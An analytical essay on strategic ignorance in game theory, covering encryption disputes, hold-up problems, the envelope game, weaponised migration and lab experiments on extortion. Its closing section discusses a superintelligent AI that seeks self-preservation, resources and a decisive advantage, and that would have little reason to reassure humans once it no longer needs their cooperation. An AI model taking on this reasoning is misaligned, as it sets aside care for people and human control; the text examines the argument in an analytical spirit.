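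Governments could replace the demand that companies keep keys with other demands that companies could meet without ever holding them, though each has its own problems. In a 2018 essay, two senior officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested that a company could silently add a police officer to a suspect's chat. This leaves the encryption intact but requires the company to deceive its user. Police can also hack a suspect's phone, but the GCHQ officials pointed out that this conflicts with pressure on governments to disclose the security flaws they find. A third option is to scan files on the user's device before they are encrypted. Apple announced such a system to detect images of child abuse in 2021 and shelved it the next year after criticism (Martin 2026, *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*).

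### When the other side makes the rules

A lawful order differs from extortion because an extortionist has no right to what he demands, while a judge applies a public law that voters can try to change, and the target can appeal. These differences matter a great deal for whether a company ought to comply. But the strategic structure is the same, because the judge and the extortionist both back a demand with a penalty, and both get nothing from a target who can't comply.

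A state is most likely to break the last of the four conditions for protection, which is that the threatener gains only from compliance. A state may gain from punishing a company that locked itself out of its users' data, because the punishment can deter other companies from doing the same. American courts generally won't hold someone in contempt for disobeying an order that is impossible to obey, but many make an exception for people who made compliance impossible in order to defeat the order.

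A state can also forbid the inability itself. Let V be what the inability is worth if the state leaves it alone, which is the earlier qD − mH − L. Let P be what it costs to have to undo it, including legal fees and lost customers, and let r be the chance that the state forbids it. Adopting it is then worthwhile only if

(1 − r)V > rP, or r < V/(V + P)

If V is 40 and P is 60, for example, the chance of a ban, r, has to be below 40%. A robber can't outlaw time-delay safes, so against him r is practically zero. Apple could limit P by withdrawing ADP in one country and keeping it everywhere else, but a company with all its customers in Britain could not.

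A company can also leave a country or shut down. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, said in 2023 that Signal would leave Britain rather than weaken its encryption. Lavabit, an American email service, shut down in 2013. The FBI was investigating one of its users, widely understood to be Edward Snowden, and a court ordered its owner, Ladar Levison, to hand over a key that would have exposed every user's traffic. He first supplied it as 11 pages of tiny print. After the judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day, he handed over a usable copy and closed the company. The threat to shut down may deter a government that values the service, but not one that would be glad to see it go.

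Finally, a state can forbid a company to disclose its demands. A Californian court barred Signal from discussing a search warrant and extended the order four times. According to Signal (2021), the court never acknowledged the company's request to lift part of the secrecy. Apple reportedly got permission to brief the American vice president about the British dispute, but not to brief Congress. If a company secretly regained access to its users' data, those users would go on trusting encryption that no longer protected them. By withdrawing ADP openly, Apple at least let its British customers know that they had lost it.

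## Powerful parties that choose not to look

Encryption that Apple can't open protects its customers from Apple as well as from governments. A customer can do very little to stop a company of that size from reading her photos, so she might store them with Apple only if she believes it can't read them. Apple then benefits from being unable to read them, even though she is no threat to it.

Most of those who gained from ignorance or inability in the earlier cases, like the clerk with the time-delay safe or the tenant at the polls, faced somebody who could hurt them. A party too strong to fear threats can also gain from ignorance, because strong parties often want things they can't simply take, such as other people's effort, skills or trust. People may withhold these from a stronger party for fear of being exploited. Its ignorance can reassure them that they won't be, as in the earlier example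 of a partner who couldn't tell which way of cheating would bring a gain.

### The hold-up problem

Economists have studied this fear most closely in the hold-up problem. Suppose a supplier can adapt a machine for one particular customer. The work costs $8,000 and raises the machine's value to that customer from $10,000 to $22,000, but nobody else wants the machine. The two sides settle the price afterwards. Once the supplier has spent the money, the customer can offer $1,000, and the supplier does best to accept, since losing $7,000 is better than losing $8,000. A supplier who expects this doesn't adapt the machine.

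The customer loses too. She would happily pay $10,000 for the adapted machine, which would give her a gain of $12,000 and the supplier a gain of $2,000. But she can't convince the supplier that she will still offer that much when the time comes.

The example comes from *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which compares people with AI models. In an earlier laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz, which used the same numbers in euros, sellers invested in 22 of 53 pairs (41.5%) even though they had no contract. When Yao and colleagues had two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, play the same kind of game, no seller ever invested. The AI sellers had judged their buyers correctly, since AI buyers who were told that the seller had already adapted the machine offered at most $1,000. People were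 more trusting than the theory assumes, but more than half of the human pairs still did not get the investment.

A contract can sometimes solve the problem without anyone staying ignorant. If the customer must either pay $15,000 or never get the machine, she will pay only for an adapted one, so adapting it is worthwhile. Under this contract, 50 of 55 human pairs and every AI pair invested. In *Contractual Solutions to the Hold-Up Problem*, Rogerson (1992) proved that fully efficient solutions exist under several assumptions about who knows what, even when many parties invest and must then agree on a joint decision.

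But the contract has to be binding. When the customer could let the $15,000 option lapse and make a new offer, the share of human pairs that invested fell to 67%, and the AI sellers stopped investing altogether. A strong party that can always reopen the deal must show in some other way that it won't take everything, possibly by not knowing how much there is to take.

### How much should the stronger side know?

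Suppose a firm is the only seller of some software. The software is worth 10 to a customer, or 20 if the customer first spends 4 on retraining its staff. The firm then names a price, which the customer can take or leave.

If the firm can always tell who has retrained, it charges those customers 20 and everyone else 10. Retraining then leaves a customer 4 worse off, so nobody retrains, and the firm earns 10 from each customer.

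The firm also earns 10 if it can never tell who has retrained. If every customer retrained, it would charge 20 and they would all regret retraining. If none did, it would charge 10 and each of them would wish they had. In the stable outcome, half of the customers retrain, and the firm charges 10 in 40% of cases and 20 in the rest. A 40% chance of saving 10 just covers the 4 that retraining costs, and with half of the customers retrained, the firm earns 10 on average at either price. The customers gain nothing on average, because 30% of sales fall through, when the firm asks 20 from somebody who hasn't retrained.

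In *The hold-up problem with flexible unobservable investments*, Krähmer (2024) analyzes a general version of this example. He shows that the seller's ignorance does help the buyer if each further improvement costs more than the last, and that the hold-up problem can even disappear. But the seller's profit is still no higher than if nobody had invested. Complete ignorance can therefore help the weaker side, but in this setting the stronger side has no selfish reason to choose it.

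The firm does better if it finds out some of the time. The next table assumes that customers know how often the firm finds out, but not whether it will find out about them.

| How often the firm finds out | Customers who retrain | Firm's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 10 |
| 30% of the time | 50% | 11.5 |
| Just under 60% of the time | 50% | 13 |
| More than 60% of the time | None | 10 |

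The firm collects 20 whenever it finds out that a customer has retrained, so information is valuable to it up to a point. But a retrained customer saves money only when the firm doesn't know and charges 10. If the firm finds out more than 60% of the time, even a guaranteed discount in the remaining cases is worth less than 4 on average, so nobody retrains. The firm would therefore pay to avoid learning that much.

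Lau (2008), in *Information and bargaining in the hold‐up problem*, found the same pattern in the two sides' combined gains. These are highest at an intermediate level of ignorance when there is only one round of bargaining, as here. If bargaining is repeated, they are highest under complete ignorance, presumably because asking too much at first no longer ends the deal.

It also matters which mistakes the stronger side makes. Nguyen and Tan (2019), in *Information control in the hold-up problem*, point out that customers invest because the seller sometimes mistakes a high-value customer for a low-value one and undercharges. The opposite mistake only loses a sale. Suppose the software firm always recognises customers who haven't retrained, but mistakes 40% of those who have for customers who haven't. Then about 71% of customers can retrain before the firm is tempted to charge everyone 20,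 and it earns about 14.3.

Nobody could arrange such precise mistakes in practice, but companies can do something similar. A manufacturer often can't set its supplier's investment by contract, because a court couldn't check it. But it can agree to limit how often it inspects the supplier's factory and which parts it sees. Nguyen and Tan show that well-designed limits can make the supplier more willing to invest.

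The same question arises with customer data. In *Profiling and Endogenous Valuation* (2026), Nguyen and Tan study a seller who can't see whether a customer has invested but may know something about what investing would cost that customer. Let the software be worth 10 or 20 as before, and let the cost of retraining vary evenly between 1 and 9. Their formulas then give these average payoffs:

| What the firm knows about each customer's cost | Firm | Customer |
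|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 | 0 |
| Nothing | 10 | 1 |
| The mix of information that is best for customers | 10 | 2 |
| The mix that is best for the firm | 13.5 | 0 |

A firm that knows everything about its customers earns only 10, the amount it could guarantee itself by charging everyone 10. It therefore has a reason to limit what it collects. This restraint may not benefit its customers, because the limits that are best for the firm leave them with nothing.

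In some markets the seller can see how much a buyer has invested but not how well the investment turned out. Hermalin and Katz (2009), in *Information and the hold‐up problem*, establish conditions under which seeing the investment harms the seller, benefits the buyer and reduces investment. Krähmer's discussion suggests that this happens because a buyer who knows the seller is watching can hold back just enough investment to make a high price not worth charging. The seller is then like the firm in the earlier output example, which earned less because it saw its competitor's choice.

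These results don't show that the stronger side should always look away. Hermalin and Katz also describe conditions under which making investment visible improves both investment and welfare. In Krähmer's summary, *Pre-Trade Private Investments* (2019) covers a case in which the investment raises the good's value to both sides and the investor sets the price. In that case, the side that didn't invest gets less when it can't see the investment.

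### When people would have been fair anyway

All of these models assume that people care only about money. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Does making specific investments unobservable boost investment incentives?* (2007), hiding investments did increase them when there was little scope for fairness, but made no difference when there was more.

The experimenters explain that hiding an investment also hides a kindness. If I can see that you spent money to make our deal more valuable, I may feel that I owe you a decent price. Hiding the investment gives you some protection from my greed, but I then can't tell whether you have treated me well, so you lose some of the benefit of my sense of fairness.

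A strong party with a good reputation may therefore gain little by choosing not to look. The case for ignorance is stronger when the other side expects no goodwill, as when dealing with a stranger or a company known for squeezing its suppliers. It might also be stronger between AI agents like those Yao and colleagues tested, since buyers who offered almost nothing for an adapted machine had little sense of fairness to lose.

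### Refusing to hear excuses

A strong party may also stay ignorant to make its own threats more believable. Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, showed that someone who depends on another person's work can be worse off when it becomes easier to find out about that work. Someone with better information finds it harder to carry out a threat to punish failure, so the worker has less reason to try.

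Suppose a supermarket chain tells its suppliers that it will drop any that fails to deliver. Half the suppliers are incompetent and always fail. A competent one delivers 90% of the time if it works hard and 50% if it doesn't. Working hard costs the supplier 2, and keeping the contract is worth 10 to it.

If the chain never asks why a delivery failed, it should drop every supplier that fails. When competent suppliers work hard, 10 out of every 11 failures come from incompetent ones, while a new supplier has an even chance of being competent. The chain's threat to drop any supplier that fails is therefore believable. Hard work raises a competent supplier's chance of keeping the contract from 50% to 90%. That increase is worth 4 to the supplier and the hard work costs it 2, so it works hard.

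Now suppose the chain can easily investigate each failure. It finds that a supplier is competent and was merely unlucky, or at least claims to have been. A replacement may well be incompetent, so the chain keeps the supplier. Competent suppliers soon notice that the chain keeps them even when they fail. They stop working hard, and their success rate falls from 90% to 50%. The chain could announce that it will ignore what it learns, but its suppliers know that ignoring it would be against the chain's interests.

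The chain gets more effort from its suppliers by keeping its distance, but it also drops one competent supplier in ten because of bad luck. It should investigate if good suppliers are rare enough, or if effort matters little enough. In a follow-up, *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (2009), Crémer showed that cutting the flow of information can also strengthen an agent's incentives to reveal what it knows.

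The chain's ignorance doesn't reassure anyone, and a competent supplier would much prefer that the chain listened to its excuses. But much like the software firm, the chain stays ignorant because it needs something from a weaker party that it can't just take. If it could see and direct everything its suppliers did, it could demand the effort directly and wouldn't have to threaten them over the results.

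### The envelope game

In a hold-up problem, people worry that a stronger partner will learn how much it could seize. They may also worry that it will learn how much it could save by breaking its word. Game theorists study this second worry with the envelope game.

Let a large company be player 1 and a small firm be player 2. The company can cooperate with the small firm or let it down. Cooperating costs the company either a little or a lot, and a sealed envelope contains the actual cost. The game has three steps:

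1. The company decides whether to open the envelope. The small firm sees whether it does, but not what is inside.
2. The small firm decides whether to deal with the company. If it refuses, both get 0.
3. If they deal, the company cooperates or lets the small firm down.

The symbols are:

- b1, what the company gains from cooperating, before subtracting the cost
- cL and cH, the low and high costs of cooperating
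- p, the chance that the cost is high
- d1, what the company gets if it lets the small firm down
- b2, what the small firm gets if the company cooperates
- d2, what the small firm gets if the company lets it down, which is less than 0

A company that has looked will cooperate when the cost is low and let the small firm down when it is high. (This assumes that d1 lies between b1 − cH and b1 − cL.) Staying ignorant is then the company's best choice when

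b2/(b2 − d2) < p < (b1 − cL − d1)/(cH − cL)

Under the left-hand condition, a high cost is likely enough that the small firm refuses to deal with a company that has looked. Under the right-hand condition, a high cost is unlikely enough that a company that hasn't looked prefers to cooperate. Both conditions have to be true, because the small firm will deal with an ignorant company only if it expects that company to cooperate.

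For example, let b1 = 4, d1 = 1, cL = 1, cH = 4, b2 = 1 and d2 = −2. Then p must be between one-third and two-thirds, so take p = 0.5. If the company doesn't look, cooperating costs it 2.5 on average and leaves it with 1.5. It would get only 1 by letting the small firm down, so it cooperates, and the small firm gets 1. If the company looks, the small firm has an even chance of getting 1 or −2, an average of −0.5. The small firm therefore refuses to deal and both get 0, which leaves the company 1.5 worse off than if it hadn't looked.

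Outside that range, ignorance doesn't help. If p is 0.2, the small firm will risk dealing with a company that has looked, so the company earns 2.6 by looking and only 2.4 by not looking. If p is 0.8, cooperating without looking would earn the company only 0.6, so it would take the 1 instead, and the small firm refuses to deal whether or not the company has looked.

The company couldn't get the same result at p = 0.5 by looking and then promising to cooperate regardless. The small firm knows that when the cost is high, the company gets 1 by breaking the promise and 0 by keeping it. Ignorance makes the promise believable because the company never learns that the cost is high. Similarly, people may value friends who help without first asking how much trouble it will be, because a friend who always asks probably sometimes says no.

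Like the bargainers in Copenhagen, the company has to be seen not looking. If it could open the envelope secretly, it would, because once the small firm has agreed to deal, looking raises the company's average payoff from 1.5 to 2. The small firm would expect this and refuse to deal. So the company might have to leave the envelope with somebody both sides trust.

### Taking away the right to refuse

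Now suppose the small firm has to deal with the company. Everything else stays the same, including the 50% chance of a high cost. In the next table, the company's average payoff comes first.

| | Company doesn't look | Company looks |
|---|---|---|
| Small firm can refuse | 1.5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Small firm can't refuse | 1.5, 1 | 2, −0.5 |

If the company looks, it now gets 3 when the cost is low and 1 when it is high, or 2 on average. If it doesn't look, it still gets 1.5. Ignorance used to make the company 1.5 better off and now makes it 0.5 worse off. The small firm is as afraid of being let down as before, but the company no longer loses anything because of that fear.

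The company may not know in advance whether the small firm will be able to refuse. If the probability that it can is k, looking earns the company 2(1 − k) on average, so in this example not looking is better only when k is more than 25%. Below that, the company does better by looking than by reassuring the firm, even though it doesn't have complete control over the firm.

A formal right to refuse may not be enough, either. Suppose the small firm would go bankrupt without the deal, so that refusing leaves it with a loss of 1 instead of 0. It would then rather deal with a company that has looked, and lose 0.5 on average, than refuse. The company can therefore look without losing the deal, even though nobody has forced the small firm to accept.

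The same reasoning applies to hold-up, where the stronger side needs the other to choose to invest as well as to sign. The software firm can set any price, but it can't make a customer retrain its staff. If it could order customers to retrain, it could then earn 20 from each, compared with about 14.3 under the most favourable kind of ignorance described above. Each customer would lose the 4 it had spent.

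Strong parties sometimes gain from not looking, but the reassurance this gives others is valuable to them only while they need someone's consent or willing effort. Wealth or military power doesn't remove that need by itself, and even a highly capable AI would have a reason to reassure people while it depended on their cooperation. A party that can compel the others, or do their work itself, would need some other reason to care about their welfare.

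## What greater strength does to the value of ignorance

A party that can compel everyone else has little need to reassure them, but enemies may still threaten it. Whether it should stay ignorant to protect itself depends largely on how much they could hurt it. We can see how by letting the harm, H, and the demand, D, in the earlier formula, qD − mH − L, vary with the target's strength.

### The formula with relative strength

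Suppose a target is r times as strong as whoever threatens it, and the harm it can suffer is 100/r. An equal could do 100 of harm, and someone a tenth as strong could do 10. The target can always refuse and take the harm, so it will never pay more than that, and the threatener demands exactly that much. Let the chance of a threat in any year, q, be 20%. Suppose also that every threatener notices the target's ignorance and gives up, so m is zero, and that the lost knowledge costs the target 5 a year. Ignorance is then worth

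20/r − 5

The numbers are invented, so only the pattern matters. Ignorance is worth 35 to a target half as strong as its threatener, 15 to an equal, and nothing at r = 4. At r = 10 it is worth −3, because the target gives up knowledge worth 5 to avoid an average loss of 2 from threats. Above r = 20, ignorance would leave the target worse off even if a threat were certain every year.

Knowledge may also be worth more to a stronger party, which can do more with it. A mining company loses far more than a shopkeeper by not knowing where the copper is. If the lost knowledge is worth 5r instead of 5, ignorance already stops being worthwhile at r = 2.

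All of this assumes that strength reduces harm, which it doesn't always do. If the weaker side holds something irreplaceable, such as a billionaire's kidnapped daughter, the harm stays at 100 and the value of ignorance stays at 15, however large r gets. The harm can also grow with strength, because a richer target has more to lose. The table gives the value of ignorance under each assumption.

| Harm | Cost of lost knowledge | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 | r = 10 |
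|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/r | 5 | 15 | 5 | 0 | −3 |
| 100/r | 5r | 15 | 0 | −15 | −48 |
| 100 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 100 | 5r | 15 | 10 | 0 | −30 |
| 100r | 5 | 15 | 35 | 75 | 195 |

Schelling thought ordinary people had enormous power to destroy, which makes the last row less far-fetched than it may look. By his "hasty calculations", a typical school-leaver in 1960 had to work fairly hard to produce $3,000 or $4,000 of value a year, but could destroy a hundred times as much if he tried. If his victims paid him 1% of what he agreed not to destroy, extortion would pay as well as a job. The damage he could do depends more on what is around him than on his own strength, so a box of matches makes him more dangerous in a warehouse than in an empty field.

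Schelling considered it fortunate that an extortionist usually has to identify himself and state his demand, which gives the police somebody to look for. Ransomware criminals who collect in cryptocurrency have partly escaped this problem. Schelling's calculation is about what weak people could do, though, not how often they try.

The formula also compares ignorance only with doing nothing, and a strong party usually has other defences. Suppose it would lose 20 a year on average to threats, but only 5 a year, in lost knowledge, if it stayed ignorant. If it instead kept a spare copy of whatever the threatener might destroy, cutting the harm from 100 to 10, it would lose 2 a year to threats. The spare is therefore better than ignorance if it costs less than 3 a year.

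### Four parts of a power gap

Since so much depends on what strength does to the harm, a single number for strength can mislead. The power gap between two parties is better thought of as how far one exceeds the other in four respects:

- preventing harm
- retaliating
- replacing what the other could destroy
- doing without the other's consent

Prevention and replacement both reduce H, and their effects multiply. If an enemy attacks something worth 100 and the target stops 90% of attacks, the expected harm is 10. If the target can also replace 90% of whatever it loses, the expected harm is 1.

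Retaliation reduces q instead. Suppose a threatener expects to lose 10r if punished, since a stronger target can hit back harder, while the most he can demand is 100/r. Threats then stop being worth making when r is a little over 3. In the first row of the table, ignorance stops being worthwhile only at a higher r, so a target with r = 3.5 that chose ignorance would be giving up knowledge to prevent threats that nobody was going to make. But retaliation deters threats only if the target knows who threatened it and is willing to bear the losses from punishing him.

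A stronger party that needs someone's consent is vulnerable to threats to withhold it. A factory owner who can't run the machines without her workers is exposed to a strike, even if nobody could damage the factory or outlast her in a lawsuit. The need for consent also determines whether reassurance is worth anything, as it did for the company with the envelope.

A party can be far ahead in most of these respects and still be vulnerable in one. For example, a government's huge army may be useless against a hacker the government can't identify.

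### Weak states that threaten stronger ones

States offer a rough test of the formula, because some are far stronger than others and many of their threats are on record. The research covers who threatens whom and how often the threats work, which is relevant to q and D, but it doesn't measure what ignorance is worth.

Weak states have repeatedly threatened strong ones, which they would seldom do if strength always reduced harm. In *Weapons of Mass Migration* (2010), the political scientist Kelly Greenhill counted at least 56 attempts between 1951 and 2006 to win concessions from other states by creating or manipulating movements of migrants and refugees, or by threatening to. The targets were generally stronger than the coercers. The United States was the most frequent target, followed by the democracies of western Europe. The number of people displaced ranged from several thousand Polish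 asylum seekers in 1994 to some 10 million East Pakistanis in 1971.

By Greenhill's figures, there was about one such attempt a year, fewer than the nearly five territorial disputes between states but more than the number of civil wars. According to an interview with her in E-International Relations (2023), the coercers got virtually everything they wanted in 57% of the cases and at least some of it in nearly 75%.

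In 1972, for instance, Idi Amin announced that he would expel most of Uganda's Asians, about 50,000 of whom held British passports. Britain was reducing its military aid to him, and he gave it 90 days to reconsider before he went ahead. In 2002 the Belarusian leader, Alexander Lukashenko, said that Belarus would not protect the Europeans from migrants unless they paid. He repeated the threat in 2004, according to *Migrants as a Weapons System* (Petty, 2022), and carried it out in 2021. In 2019 President Erdogan of Turkey warned that he would send 3.6 million refugees to Europe if it condemned or punished his military operation in Syria, according to the US Army War College's War Room.

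None of these leaders could have defeated his target in a war, but each controlled something the target couldn't easily prevent. Greenhill describes two ways this works. A sudden influx can overwhelm a country's capacity to house and process people. Or the coercer can exploit the country's own promises, because a democracy that has promised to protect refugees will look hypocritical if it turns them away and will anger some of its voters if it doesn't. In the mid-1980s, East Germany flew in migrants from South and Southeast Asia to put pressure on West Germany. An observer on the western side remarked that when West Germans got angry about the arrivals, others could portray their country as racist and in breach of its own constitution.

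Binding yourself can also make you less safe. When the pharmacy installed a time-delay safe, it gave up the option of complying with a demand. By promising to protect refugees, these countries instead gave up the easiest way of avoiding the harm, which makes a threat against them more effective. It may still be right to keep the promise, since protecting people who flee persecution is valuable in itself.

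#### How far to trust the count

Governments seldom admit to using migrants this way, so observers have to infer their intentions. Most saw Amin's expulsion as a way of seizing property, which it also was. Greenhill set aside eight further cases as suggestive but inconclusive. Experts can also classify the same episode differently. Petty describes Lukashenko's actions in 2021 as an attempt to force concessions, whereas Greenhill, in *E-International Relations*, treats them as an example of a separate category, in which one government tries to humiliate or destabilise another. In a later interview, *Dr. Kelly Greenhill on the Weaponization of Migration* (Nahabedian, 2025), she says that it can be difficult to tell deliberate pressure from a "happy accident".

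The success rates are less reliable than the count of attempts. Greenhill suggests that they may be high because coercers use the tactic only against targets they think are very vulnerable. A threat that a weak government made in private and then dropped would be unlikely to appear in any record, which would also push the rate up. And a coercer with several demands counts as partly successful if it gets one of them. Her second edition was due to add dozens of cases, including older ones she had missed, so the percentages may change.

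Powerful states also used the tactic in some of the 56 cases. In 1954 and 1955, the United States offered inducements for people to leave North Vietnam. Greenhill says powerful states use the tactic when force looks too costly or too likely to escalate.

In the formula, the frequency of threats matters as much as their success rate. With one attempt a year spread over at least two dozen targets, a typical target faced about a 4% chance or less of being threatened each year. If q is 4% and the harm is 100, ignorance prevents an expected loss of 4, so if it also causes a loss of 5, its net value is −1. Strong countries face many other kinds of threat, and the United States faced this one more often than most. But a high success rate against strong targets is not enough to make ignorance worthwhile if such threats are rare.

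#### What the targets could do

Being unable to concede probably would not have made these countries much safer. Lukashenko seems to have wanted to punish the European Union for its sanctions and for refusing to accept his disputed re-election, so he gained something from the crisis itself. Petty points out that European governments ended up treating him as the country's de facto leader, even if only to sanction him. A coercer like that can also switch easily between demands for money, recognition and silence, and a law against paying him would have removed only the demand for money.

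The targets mostly tried to reduce the harm instead. After Lukashenko's early threats, EU states pledged more than half a billion euros for border security, but this didn't prevent the crisis of 2021. They have also paid countries along the migrants' routes to hold people back. Greenhill told Nahabedian that this gives those countries leverage, because they can threaten to stop. A strong state that pays a neighbour to guard its border prevents some harm but becomes more dependent on the neighbour's cooperation.

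A target can also take the migrants in. If it says it will accept everybody, the coercer has nothing left to threaten. Bender, in *Against weaponised migration*, argues for something similar on moral and strategic grounds. He thinks the EU accepts Lukashenko's terms when it describes migration as a weapon, and should treat the people at the border as asylum seekers. Where it is possible, accepting the migrants is the most attractive defence, because it also helps the people everybody else is using, some of whom died in the cold at the Polish and Latvian borders in 2021. But Greenhill thinks this defence depends less on how many people arrive than on whether the public sees them as threatening, and coercers know this and choose accordingly.

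Böhmelt (2025), in *Coercive engineered migrations and environmental stress*, notes that such coercion is more likely to succeed against domestically unstable states. So a country's wealth and army are a poor guide to how well it can resist this threat.

The parties making threats may also be getting weaker. Banulescu-Bogdan (2026) testified to the US Congress that recent incidents may have involved smugglers, militias or criminal gangs as well as governments. Greenhill argued in *Interview with Kelly Greenhill* (2015) that such groups find it hard to set off a mass movement of people themselves, for logistical reasons.

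### When the stronger state makes the threat

Migration is an exception to a more general pattern. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) reports that states that use military threats to make another state do something typically threaten much weaker ones. Surprisingly, these threats often fail.

Sechser's explanation is that a weak state worries about its reputation. Suppose a strong neighbour demands land worth 10 to a weak state, and a war would cost the weak state 30. Handing over the land would be better than fighting if the demands ended there. But if giving in would invite further demands that cost the weak state another 25, yielding costs 35 in total, and it does better to fight. The neighbour could still avoid a war by offering compensation worth a little more than 5, or by asking for less. If it thinks the weak state's reputation is worth only 15, not 25, it will expect the threat to work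 without either concession, and the weak state will fight.

In Sechser's model, military strength makes this mistake more likely. One reason might be that a very strong state is especially likely to make further demands, and only the weak state knows how much it fears them. Sechser illustrates the argument with the 1939 crisis, when Finland refused Soviet demands for territory and the Soviet Union invaded. A single crisis can show that the mechanism is plausible, but not how many failed threats it explains.

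The failure rate of strong states' threats may be misleading. When a strong state's wishes are obvious, a weak one may go along with them before anybody makes a threat, so its compliance isn't counted as a successful threat. Explicit threats would then be most common against states that had already decided to resist. Frequent failures therefore don't show that being strong is a disadvantage overall.

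*Coercion, Survival, and War* offers another explanation for the failures, arguing that strong states sometimes demand so much that conceding would endanger the target. Finland fits this account about as well as it fits Sechser's, because losing border territory could have both made the country harder to defend and invited the next demand. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, add that a target has to believe both that the challenger will punish defiance and that it will hold back if the target complies. They argue that the second belief depends on the challenger's power and its reputation for restraint. A state that could easily return next year with a bigger demand may therefore find it hard to get what it wants this year, so it has reason to reassure the target even while threatening it.

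Weak states gained most from ignorance in the first version of the formula, but that version assumed that a threatener who can't get compliance gives up. If a constitution forbids a government to sign away territory, a stronger neighbour can still send in its army and take the territory. Inability to comply is much more useful for protecting things that nobody can seize by force, such as a password that the victim really doesn't know.

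A weak target may be better protected if the strong party doesn't know about *her*. Schelling discusses Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, in which Angelo plans to execute a prisoner. When the prisoner's sister comes to plead for him, Angelo offers her a dishonourable bargain. She refuses, and he threatens to torture her brother as well. Torturing the prisoner would have gained Angelo nothing until she showed that she cared, which gave him somebody to threaten. Similarly, Schelling notes that kidnappers can't operate properly if they can't tell in advance who is rich. A target that is conspicuously strong or wealthy has lost this protection, so its q may rise even while its H falls.

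### Players who could replace their partners

Real states differ in so many ways that the effect of power is hard to isolate. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, isolated it in a laboratory by giving one player in each group a single advantage, the right to replace a partner.

The players faced a prisoner's dilemma for 60 rounds. If both players in a pair cooperated, each earned 30 cents, and if neither did, each earned 10. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 50 cents. One person in each group, the "double player", played a separate game against each of two partners at the same time. In 17 groups the partners stayed the same throughout. In another 29 groups a third partner waited without pay, and after every ten rounds the double player could swap one of the active partners for the one waiting.

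Hilbe and colleagues called double players extortioners if they cooperated clearly less often than their partners but still made it pay for their partners to cooperate. Only 1 of the 17 double players without the power to replace their partners met this definition, compared with 13 of the 29 who had it. In both versions, about 76% of double players made cooperation pay for their partners. But only 3 of the 17 without the power cooperated clearly less often than their partners, compared with 15 of the 29 with it. So this power mostly changed how much the stronger players cooperated in return.

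| Average earnings per game, with replacement | Double player | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Double player was an extortioner | 27.1 cents | 16.1 cents |
| Double player was not | 22.1 cents | 22.1 cents |

Extortioners gained almost entirely at their partners' expense, since the two sides together earned about the same with or without extortion. Extortioners cooperated in 37% of rounds and their partners in 59%. Partners who resisted cooperating did badly. Double players replaced a partner 61% of the time when that partner had cooperated less than the other one, and 21% of the time otherwise. An extortioner's least cooperative partner earned €4.59 on average, compared with €7.53 for a non-extortioner's least cooperative partner.

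Nobody assigned players to be extortioners, so some of that difference may come from which partners they had. The comparison between versions is more reliable, though there were few groups. Encouragingly, 16 of the 29 double players who could replace their partners didn't become extortioners. Some may have been fair-minded, and others may have tried extortion and done it badly. In the Max Planck Society's *A wolf in sheep's clothing*, Milinski says a boss who relies only on exploitation doesn't succeed, because the strategy needs occasional cooperation.

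"Extortion" here is looser than the kind the pharmacy clerk faced. The players stated no demands, and a double player could gain directly by swapping an uncooperative partner for a better one, so the threat of replacement was easy to believe. A double player lost nothing by sending somebody to the bench, whereas a Chilean landlord would have lost trained workers by evicting people at random. A partner who had arranged to be unable to cooperate would probably just have been replaced.

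## A capable AI facing humans

The laboratory players who could replace their partners had only that one advantage over them, but an AI far more capable than any person might one day be able to stop most attacks, punish the attackers, rebuild whatever they destroyed and manage without anybody's help. Strategic ignorance would then seem to be of little use to it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives most of an argument for this conclusion in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), though he doesn't quite draw it.

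### Why almost any agent would want to know more

Bostrom argues that an AI could combine great intelligence with nearly any final goal, such as making paperclips or calculating the decimals of pi. But some things help with so many goals that most intelligent agents would tend to seek them. His examples of these convergent instrumental goals include staying in existence, acquiring resources and becoming more intelligent. Knowledge, like intelligence, helps with many goals. An AI needs to know where to find iron ore whether it makes paperclips or builds hospitals.

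He then lists exceptions. Information may take more resources to gather and store than it is worth, or an agent may be able to rely on someone else's expertise. An agent may also have a final goal of not knowing something. It may also face incentives from strategic commitments, from what its knowledge signals to others, or from other people's preferences about what it knows. He says all these reasons often apply to humans.

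*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2009) uses the term "commitment hazard" for the risk that learning something will weaken your ability to commit yourself. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold can't reliably swerve in time, so an opponent who sees the blindfold had better swerve first.

The 2012 paper also describes a special case in which an agent would place a very high value on improving its own intelligence. The agent's goals are fairly unbounded, so it can always achieve more with more resources, and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Becoming the first might give it a decisive advantage and let it shape the future as it likes.

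The full argument needs two further steps, which the table marks as inferences.

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Most goals give an agent reason to seek knowledge. | Bostrom |
| Strategic commitments can give it reason to prefer less. | Bostrom |
| This exception often matters to humans. | Bostrom |
| It matters because humans live among equals who can partly tell what they know. | Inference |
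| The first superintelligence would value greater intelligence very highly. | Bostrom, if its goals are fairly unbounded |
| Strategic ignorance would be worth little to it. | Inference |

The inference about equals who can partly tell what we know has some support. Bostrom mentions the environment that humans live in, and in a footnote gives the standard result that the value of information is never negative. He warns that this result assumes agents aren't transparent to one another, which is often false. An AI that nobody could observe would gain from information, as the card player did by peeking in secret.

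The final step is weaker, because an agent can put an enormous value on intelligence and still gain from not knowing one particular thing. Bostrom allows that an AI without significant rivals might keep to an earlier binding commitment even after it became inconvenient. He also says that an AI unsure whether it has powerful rivals would face strategic complications that nobody fully understands. So the argument supports only the conclusion that ignorance would be worth little to an AI whose only possible threateners are much weaker.

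### One fact at a time

Strategic ignorance usually concerns a single fact or key. The bargainers in Copenhagen refused to look at one number, which gave them no reason to avoid other information.

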